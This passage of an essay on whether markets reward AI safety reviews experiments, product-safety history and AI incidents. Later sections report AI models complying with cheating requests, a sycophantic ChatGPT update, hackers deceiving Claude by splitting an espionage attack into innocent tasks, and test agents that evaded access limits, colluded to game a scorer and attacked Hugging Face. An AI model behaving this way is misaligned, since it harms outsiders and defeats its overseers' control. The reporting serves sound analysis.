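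Bartling and colleagues found that Swiss and Chinese participants showed the same concern for others when dividing money, but the harmful product was significantly more common in the Chinese market than in the Swiss one. People's concern for strangers in a giving game therefore may not predict how they shop, and a figure from Zurich may not hold in other countries where AI companies sell the same model.

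### More victims and richer buyers

AI can also spread harm thinly across many people. *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2019) compared markets in which one person bore the loss with markets in which many people shared it. Buyers and sellers were again willing to spare outsiders, and spreading the harm changed that willingness only slightly. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the study as a successful replication of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, but it is not an independent one, since Bartling and Weber worked on both.

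The result suggests that buyers can take harm into account even when it is spread over many people, at least if they know the total. But a laboratory experiment can only spread harm over its participants. None of them has to imagine a millionth of a cent of expected harm to each of 8 billion strangers, and buyers may not add up such amounts correctly.

In *Is Social Responsibility a Normal Good?*, Bartling, Valero and Weber tested whether people pay more to protect strangers as they get richer. Their experimental market had six sellers, six buyers and six bystanders. Sellers could choose among 11 versions of a product. The cheapest version cost 20 points to make and took a total of 60 points from the bystanders, and each extra point spent on production reduced this harm by six points. After ten rounds, some groups of buyers began to receive a higher income.

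Richer buyers chose less harmful products, but the effect was very modest unless their income rose a great deal, about as much as China's income per head did between 2006 and 2017. Sellers also raised their markups on the less harmful versions because richer buyers would pay more for them, so some of the buyers' extra generosity went to sellers instead of bystanders. A company that sells an AI model as the responsible choice could do the same.

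The paper also describes a 2017 experiment by Jana Friedrichsen with the opposite result. In 17.7% of their choices, poorer buyers favoured a firm that paid its worker more, compared with 10.2% for richer buyers. That study had 37 buyers, and its workers earned more than the firms did, so a buyer who wanted equality might have preferred to help the firm. *The causal effect of income on market social responsibility* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2024), the later version of the paper, covers three laboratory and online experiments, and higher income led to more purchases of responsible products in all three. I lean towards thinking the effect is real, but at ordinary rates of growth it is too small to give outsiders much protection soon.

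### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Buyers in these markets gave up a few dollars at most, whereas *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys that asked Americans about giving up their lives. The surveys ran between June and November 2015 and paid about 1,900 respondents 25 cents each. Most of the questions described a self-driving car that is about to hit pedestrians and can spare them only by swerving and killing its own passenger.

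In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

The third survey asked 259 people how likely they would be to buy such a car, on a scale that went up to 100. Respondents imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers even if it has to kill 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that minimises deaths and would therefore sacrifice the respondent and a family member. Even with a relative in the car, the same people on average rated the sacrifice as moral.

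The fourth survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among different ways of programming a car, and compared what they wanted for themselves with what they wanted for everyone else. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

This looks far more selfish than the behaviour in Zurich, but the same degree of concern could produce both. Someone who gives a stranger's life a tenth of the weight of his own counts ten pedestrians as roughly equal to himself. If the relative beside him counts as much as he does, then ten pedestrians weigh less than the two people in the car, and 20 pedestrians weigh about the same. He can sincerely believe that the car should minimise deaths, because morality as he sees it counts everyone equally, and still not want to buy it. (Lives aren't points,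 of course, and the surveys didn't estimate anybody's concern for strangers.)

Respondents wanted other people to own self-sacrificing cars, but they did not generally support a law requiring the sacrifice. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for such a law stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

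Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. As a very crude illustration, if 59% of drivers would switch without the law and 21% with it, and self-driving cars prevent 90% of deaths (the most optimistic figure they cite), unregulated cars would prevent 531 of every 1,000 deaths that would otherwise occur. Regulated cars could prevent at most 210, even if the law eliminated every remaining death in accidents involving them. They add that the gap reflects public feeling at the very start of a new debate and may not last.

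The argument depends on what people do when they refuse the regulated product. A driver who rejects a self-driving car keeps driving himself, which is more dangerous to everyone. Someone who gives up a chatbot because it won't help with fraud may do less harm without it, unless he finds another that will.

### People who want the machine to cheat

The buyers in Zurich and the car owners in the surveys did not want to hurt anyone, but they were unwilling to pay too much to avoid it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who could profit from a machine's dishonesty.

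In the first task, participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported each one, earning from one cent for a reported one up to six cents for a six. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. The researchers paid the extra money. The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

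| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose examples of honest or dishonest reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Changing the labels on the dial didn't alter the result either, so it doesn't seem to come from participants misunderstanding the word "accuracy".

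Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die-roll task they asked for no more cheating from the AI than from the human. In a statement under the same title, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that the language model GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus by complying.

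The second task had a more sympathetic victim. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of what they declared to the Red Cross, a charity they strongly supported on average. People who instructed an AI wanted it to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than those who instructed a human (85.0%). If those requests were followed, the Red Cross would lose about 6 cents of every dollar earned with an AI agent and a little over 5 with a human one. But the AI carried out 61% of the requests to declare nothing, while human agents carried out only 26%.

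These rates describe GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which their makers have since replaced, and newer models may refuse more often. Even among these four, though, being newer didn't guarantee more refusals. When Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the instructions, the warnings had the most effect on GPT-4, the oldest model. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. In the tax task, a specific reminder in the model's background instructions made no detectable difference. A company can't write a separate ban for every kind of cheating its customers might think of, and customers who want to cheat won't add one to their own messages.

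The finding most relevant to markets comes from a supplementary study in which participants chose an agent after seeing a series of its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Disclosure therefore led people to choose the dishonest agents, and an honest AI would have lost customers by carrying a trustworthy certificate of honesty.

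More encouragingly, after trying every option, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which would help victims and courts.

### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict comes from differences in how much participants had to give up to spare others a given loss. In the Zurich experiment, each point spent on the harmless product saved someone six points. In the tax game, hiding a dollar of income gained the participant 35 cents and cost the Red Cross 35 cents. Someone who cared a tenth as much about the Red Cross's money as about his own would declare nothing, yet people wanted to declare more than 80% of their income. A dislike of lying explains this more easily than concern for the victim does.

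The results with the dial support this explanation. The dial changed neither the victim nor the sums at stake, so less concern for the victim can't explain the fall in honesty from 95% to 15%. It let participants profit from a lie without having to tell it themselves. AI agents similarly let users profit from wrongdoing without having to ask for it. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million and never has to ask it to break into anything.

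The victims in Zurich were also unusually visible. Bystanders took part in the same experiment as the buyers, and buyers who looked knew exactly how much a purchase would harm a bystander. An AI user's choice carries a small chance of harming someone he will never meet, so 0.09 may well be too high for many AI products. On the other hand, protecting outsiders may only require him to give up a few dollars a month or put up with an occasional refusal, which is closer to the stakes in Zurich than to dying in a car.

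Hypothetical questions also distort answers, and in the car surveys they may have made people look more selfish than they would be when buying a car. Respondents had to picture a crash in which their own car kills them. Suppose the chance of such a crash over the life of the car is one in a million, and a buyer would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. The self-sacrificing car is then only $10 worse for him, which he might overlook if he liked its other features. But respondents could also approve of the sacrifice without having to buy the car, so their moral approval is no better a guide to what they would buy.

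Finally, the average buyer's concern matters less for misuse than for ordinary side effects. If 990 of 1,000 customers would pay extra for an AI that refuses to help with fraud, the other ten can still defraud people as long as one seller offers a capable system that will help them. The Zurich market always had some sellers willing to supply the harmful product.

None of these studies measures what buyers would pay for an AI system that is safer for outsiders. The car surveys come close, but respondents rated how likely they were to buy, not how much they would pay, and none had to buy anything. The supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues involved a choice between agents with different dispositions, but it didn't measure how much people would pay for an honest one. A direct test could offer participants two AI assistants for the tax game, one that declares all their income and one that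 hides some of it, and vary the price of each. It would have to report the whole range of answers, since some people would pay extra for the honest assistant and others for the one that cheats.

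## Evidence from cars, restaurants and software security

Laboratory markets last only an hour or two, too short for sellers to redesign a product or for inspectors to become lenient. Restaurants, carmakers and software companies have had decades to respond to ratings, lawsuits and regulation. The three industries also differ in whom they harm. Dirty kitchens harm diners, badly shaped bonnets harm pedestrians, and insecure software can harm both its owner and strangers.

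### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display the results of their hygiene inspections. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s or a C for the 70s. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score.

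*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection records with tax data on 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors arrived at random times, so in any quarter some restaurants had grade cards and others were still waiting for one. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Once a city made display compulsory, restaurants with an A earned 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Those with a B gained 0.7% and those with a C lost 1%. Average hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, after allowing for changes in how inspectors calculated them.

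For several months, some cities let restaurants choose whether to display their grade cards. There, Jin and Leslie found no significant difference in revenue between restaurants with an A and those with a B or C. They suspect that people who saw no card assumed the inspector hadn't come yet. Dye's theory of disclosure predicts this result, since a seller loses little by staying silent when customers think the seller may not have a test result. Scores still rose by 3.25 points in these cities, possibly because owners expected display to become compulsory.

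Part of the improvement probably came from lenient grading. After the cards arrived, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked a violation when a kitchen was a point or two short of an A. The Transparency Policy Project describes later research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

To check whether kitchens had really become cleaner, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions. They estimated that compulsory cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials often cited this result.

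The evidence that restaurant hygiene grading reduced illness in Los Angeles County has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) point out that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the years before grading. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. Between 1997 and 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 40% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants.

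Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties as though they had introduced the cards in 1998. None had changed its grading that year, yet the method produced an apparent fall in hospital admissions of about a quarter, similar to the result for Los Angeles. When the researchers compared Los Angeles with those counties directly and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the effect of the cards disappeared.

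Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, agree that the decline in Los Angeles is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, though still pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggest the cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. I find the outbreak a much better explanation, since it began to recede before there were any cards. But this doesn't prove that the cards had no effect on health. In a summary of their working paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader concede that the improved designs couldn't detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions.

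Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably do prefer restaurants that display good grades, and restaurants probably do work to earn them, but the benefit to health is unproven. With an AI safety label, customers could likewise easily favour the model with the better grade, and companies could raise their scores, without anyone being able to show that the models did less harm.

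Grading also suits restaurants better than AI. Many diners come back, so even without grade cards a restaurant has some reason to avoid poisoning them. An article in *Choices* magazine reports that hygiene tends to be worse in areas with many tourists, who don't return. AI subscribers renew every month, which should give developers a similar reason to avoid faults, but only those that subscribers notice. Inspectors also know what a dirty kitchen looks like, whereas there is no agreed list of the circumstances in which an AI agent might misbehave. A kitchen can get dirty again after an inspection, but it is still the same kitchen, whereas a developer may replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

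The way hygiene scores are presented also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which the review site Yelp posted scores for restaurants in San Francisco. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to earn a second. A grade would be harder to design for a product with many uses. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie cautioned that customers of American health insurers want different things, and that insurers might pursue a high grade even if its criteria were not the best ones for patients.

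### When customers punish a company

Customers sometimes react to a dangerous product without any official grade. Polinsky and Shavell collect examples from the press and from academic studies.

| Product | What customers heard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol painkillers, 1982 | Contaminated capsules had killed seven people | Market share fell from 35% to 5% |
| Odwalla juice, 1996 | *E. coli* bacteria had killed one person and made about 60 ill | Sales fell by 90% |
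| Audi cars, mid-1980s | Cars were accelerating suddenly | US sales fell by 69% |
| Suzuki Samurai, 1988 | A consumer magazine called it unsafe to drive | Sales fell by 63% |
| Mattel toys, 2007 | The company had recalled toys containing lead | Sales fell by 19% |

These are large penalties, and a company that expects them has a strong reason to be careful. Tylenol's share recovered to 24% by the end of 1982, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons, so customers may also reward a company for visibly fixing a problem. But Polinsky and Shavell chose these cases because sales fell, so we can't use them to estimate how often a dangerous product escapes notice. Customers can also punish a company for a fault its product may not have, as in the Audi case, where a later government study attributed the problem to the drivers.

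The people at risk in these cases were mainly customers and their families, though a car that accelerates suddenly can also hit a pedestrian or another car. The harm was also dramatic and easy to connect to a brand. Polinsky and Shavell expect a weaker market reaction, or none, when harm is small or rare, takes years to appear, or is hard to trace to the product. Many of the harms people worry about from AI fit that description. A popular chatbot that told thousands of users to mix the wrong household chemicals could lose customers as fast as Odwalla did, but one that gave slightly worse legal advice than its rivals might never lose any.

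One advantage of size is that journalists and regulators watch widely sold products closely, because a fault in one affects many people. A leading chatbot gets this attention, but a model that a small company has adapted for dentists probably doesn't, so the company's customers are less likely to hear about a problem.

### Did lawsuits make products safer?

If customers and regulators already push companies towards safety, liability may add little. The enormous increase in American product liability lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s provided a rough test of this, and Polinsky and Shavell review what happened to accidents.

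Liability costs for manufacturers of small private aircraft rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Robert Martin compared the trend in fatal accidents in the two decades before 1970, when manufacturers did not face strict liability, with that in the two decades after. The accident rate fell in both periods, but more slowly in the second. Randy Nelson and James Drews later found that strict liability had increased accidents, because it reduced sales of new aircraft and people kept flying older, more dangerous ones.

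Richard Manning studied the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Lawsuits against its makers rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. Concern about reputation and pressure from regulators mainly drove the repairs. Liability was never necessary for them, although in some cases it may have been enough by itself or made them happen sooner.

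In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), Viscusi reviews the same question and reports that moderate liability costs are associated with more spending on research and new products, and very high costs with less. Viscusi also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who estimated that laws restricting liability prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths over two decades. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Rubin and Shepherd's explanation is that liability raises the price of goods and services that keep people safe.

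I would not put much weight on any one of these results. Most compare periods in which many other things changed, and an accident rate that has already fallen a long way is harder to cut further. Still, if liability had made these products dramatically safer, researchers should have seen the effect.

This finding doesn't apply directly to AI. Pilots have good reason to study an aircraft's safety record before they fly in it, and federal regulators set detailed standards for its design, manufacture and maintenance. Liability added to these two pressures for safety. No American regulator certifies AI models in that way before their release, and buyers can't look up a model's accident rate. The studies also mostly cover people who used the product, or whose parents chose it for them, although road deaths include pedestrians and people in other cars. They therefore provide little evidence about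 liability for harm to outsiders, where even Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to do more good.

### Protecting the driver and protecting the pedestrian

Car buyers pay for their own safety. Polinsky and Shavell cite research showing that Volvo could charge one of the highest premiums for its cars, apparently because of their crash-test results and safety features. Carmakers also fitted many cars with electronic stability control, which reduces skidding and rollovers, before American law required it. Regulation still added to safety. One study that Polinsky and Shavell cite concluded that American safety standards had saved as many as 9,200 lives by the late 1970s.

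Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, began rating protection for car occupants and pedestrians in 1997. This allows a fairly direct comparison, because the same organisation tested the same cars and buyers could read both ratings.

Carmakers improved their occupant ratings much faster than their pedestrian ratings. The Volvo S40 earned four stars for protecting its occupants in 1997, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five. The separate pedestrian scale went up to four stars, and for years most cars got only one or two. The Citroën C6 was the first to earn all four, in 2005, with a bonnet that springs up to cushion a pedestrian's head.

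At about the same time, a 2003 European directive required new models to pass pedestrian protection tests from October 2005. In 2009, Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings with a single overall one and set a minimum pedestrian score for five stars. A company that wanted to advertise five stars to buyers worried about their own families now had to protect pedestrians too.

This history fits the externality explanation, because publishing the pedestrian rating did little while buyers were free to ignore it. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the two star scales aren't equivalent, pedestrian protection may have been harder to engineer, and European law already required occupant crash tests for new models from 1998. The legal requirement for pedestrian protection and the combined rating also came so close together that their effects can't be separated.

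Vehicle weight is a purer case of harm to outsiders, since anyone can see that a pickup truck is heavier than a hatchback. *Pounds That Kill* (2014), by Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer, uses American accident data to estimate that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death in the struck car by 40% to 50%, holding that car's own weight constant. If two in every 1,000 collisions would have killed someone in the struck car, about three would with the heavier vehicle. The paper puts the total cost to others at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents on each gallon of petrol.

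Better information could increase the harm that heavy cars do to people outside them. Extra weight protects the people inside, so a buyer who learns more about the physics of collisions has a selfish reason to choose the heavier car. Respondents to the surveys about self-driving cars faced the same conflict, but car buyers face it in real purchases. AI agents could also create this conflict if the agent that gets its owner the best deal does so by misleading everyone it negotiates with. A reliable rating of how well agents serve their owners would then steer customers towards the dishonest agent.

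Cars also show that being able to trace harm isn't enough. After a serious crash, the police usually know which vehicles were involved and who was driving. But a driver who isn't at fault owes nothing for having chosen a heavy car, even if its weight kills someone. Similarly, good records of what an AI agent did would help a victim only if the law made somebody responsible for the harm. Cars are also easier to regulate because their weight barely changes after testing, whereas a developer can change an AI model's behaviour with an update, and a user can change it with new instructions.

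### Insecure software

Software security has both problems and is the closest of these markets to AI. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compare the software market to Akerlof's market for used cars, because a secure program and an insecure one look the same on the screen. Companies therefore have little reason to spend money on security, especially when being first to market matters more.

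The externality arises because criminals often break into a computer to harm people other than its owner. They assemble thousands of hijacked machines into a "botnet" and use it to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice only that it is a bit slow. Anderson had observed in 2001 that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers from a virus, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

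In 2016, a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other household devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Attackers used the devices to disrupt major websites. A camera's owner might not have known it was insecure, but many owners who did know would have had little reason to care, because the camera still worked.

An experiment at an internet provider comes close to separating the two explanations. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Orçun Çetin and colleagues studied 220 customers whose devices were infected with the Mirai malware. The provider emailed some of them about the infection, cut others off from most of the internet until they dealt with it, and did nothing about the rest. The emails made no observable difference compared with doing nothing. Of the customers who were cut off, 92% had removed the infection within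 two weeks.

Information alone therefore didn't help, but making the infection inconvenient for the owner did. The experiment is limited because many people probably never read the email, and because a blocked connection is also a very effective way to get someone's attention. Between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared without any warning, perhaps because Mirai doesn't survive a restart. Even so, the provider reached customers who had no stake of their own in the problem, without having to persuade them to care about strangers.

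Labels have a mixed record. Benjamin Edelman found in 2006 that websites displaying a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dishonest sites had more to gain from the seal, and the company that issued it didn't check them strictly enough. Anderson and Moore describe a similar weakness in formal security evaluations, where the software company chooses and pays the evaluator, so it can look for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues tried to solve this problem for AI regulators.

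Governments have since introduced better-designed labels for connected devices. Finland launched one in 2019, and Singapore followed in 2020 with a label that has four levels of security for buyers to compare. In survey experiments, people say they would pay more for a device with a security label. There is much less evidence about what they do in shops, or about whether labels reduce attacks on outsiders. A buyer who only wants to keep strangers from watching through his camera may not care about the rest of what the label covers.

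One advantage of rules is that they don't depend on what buyers want. Since April 2024, British law has banned the sale of connected devices with a common default password, the weakness that Mirai exploited. Manufacturers must also state how long they will provide security updates. The European Union adopted broader requirements in its Cyber Resilience Act later in 2024, most of which are due to apply from December 2027. It is too early to know how much either law will reduce attacks, and old devices will remain online for years. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that an older kind of rule, American laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, had reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. But the victims were often the companies' own customers, who could take their business elsewhere.

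Default passwords are unusually easy to regulate because an inspector can check for one in a minute and it means the same thing in every device. Most security flaws are harder to regulate, because a program that passed every test can become unsafe without changing when someone finds a new way to attack it. The same is true of AI models, since users keep discovering new instructions that get around their safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond with an update, but the update may also change behaviour that the tests had covered. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it, and the users who most want to cause harm have the least reason to switch.

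## AI incidents by who was harmed and who could have known

AI systems have now caused enough documented harm that we can ask, as with kitchens and cameras, who was harmed and who could have known beforehand. The table covers five of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Who suffered | What the buyer could have known | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to ChatGPT, April 2025 | Users, and possibly people they dealt with | Gross flattery was obvious, but mild flattery was easy to miss | Some of its testers thought the behaviour felt off |
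| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | Some of about 30 targeted organisations | The buyers were the spies | Misuse was possible, but it didn't know who these customers were |
| Sexual images from Grok, December 2025 to January 2026 | The people in the pictures | Everything relevant | The images appeared on its own social network |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | No buyer was involved | It had seen warning signs since May |
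| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | At least three organisations | No buyer was involved | It disclosed the first cases in late July |

### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

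OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. The small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not specifically check for flattery, and the company released the update based on the users' response.

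The worst of the flattery was easy to see. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it replied by celebrating the hunger. Users complained, and OpenAI acted within days. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users may never complain about milder flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants who talked to a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers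 as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

AI flattery is mainly an internality, since the users harm themselves. Suppose flattery will cost a user $30 in bad decisions over the next year, and he enjoys it as much as he would enjoy $5. If he gives those later losses a tenth of their proper weight, he counts them as $3 and will pay up to $2 extra to be flattered. A certificate that confirms the $30 loss doesn't help if he already knows about the harm and discounts it. Making the company pay for harm to outsiders doesn't help either, because the person harmed is the user.

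But flattery also involves a little hidden behaviour and a little harm to outsiders. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as biased. So some users don't know they are being flattered, and a trustworthy label might change their choice. The other person in the quarrel never chose the chatbot but loses an apology because of it, which is a small externality.

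OpenAI's quick reversal shows that a company can respond to harm that its customers enjoy, at least when the harm is embarrassing enough. It gives less reason to expect a company to fix a version that flatters people just enough to keep them coming back. At least eight American states have since sued OpenAI, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. They allege that ChatGPT feigns compassion while giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

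### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and the estimate doesn't show how many were of real people who hadn't consented.

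Neither the users nor the developer, xAI, lacked information. Users knew what they were asking for, and Grok often posted the result publicly under the original photograph. xAI could see this happening on a social network it owned.

X first restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Hay and Spier's theory suggests this was a doubtful remedy, because someone who badly wants a sexual picture of a colleague may well pay a few dollars for it, while harmless users, such as people making birthday cards, leave. Payment details do help somewhat, by making users easier to trace. A few days later, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. Pressure from governments seems more likely to have caused the change than pressure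 from customers, though X may also have worried about its advertisers.

Many of the women in the pictures used X and could have chosen another social network, but leaving would have given them almost no protection. Anyone who had saved a woman's photograph could still upload it after she closed her account, and she would lose her audience.

### Spies who had to fool the model

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs, to try to break into organisations around the world. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that, according to the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, the hackers had about 30 targets and succeeded in a limited number of intrusions.

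Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this sort of work, so the hackers had to deceive it. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the hackers split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks that didn't reveal its overall purpose. Anthropic estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign.

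This reverses the usual information problem, since the spies knew why they wanted the product and Anthropic didn't. Better information about Claude's disposition would not have helped the victims, and it might have helped the spies choose a model that was easier to fool. It would have been useful to know more about the customers, but only Anthropic and its resellers could have collected that information. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that it verifies customers less thoroughly through some sales channels than through others.

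A developer may sometimes know more about a dangerous customer than anyone else does. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had information that might have saved outsiders. No customer had a reason to pay OpenAI to act on it, and some customers would pay for a service that never reports anyone.

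### An attack that began in a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards its products have, to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, and for 198 of them no model had ever produced a correct answer.

OpenAI invited two members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate an incident involving AI agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging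 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because it would help the other agents.

The damage was fairly limited. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had also opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind.

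OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. One of its agents tried to break through the limits on its internet access on 8 May. By 26 May, agents had succeeded, and around then an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet use. A security alarm went off on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken it over. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

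Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding didn't recognize the importance of the messages. The company therefore had most of the relevant facts, but nobody had put them together. Doing so would probably have cost little compared with the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face passwords among the files its agents had left on another company's service until 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords during its own investigation, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face is a technology company with a capable security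 team, and OpenAI came forward, but a victim such as a dentist's office might never have traced the attack.

### Harm before anything is on sale

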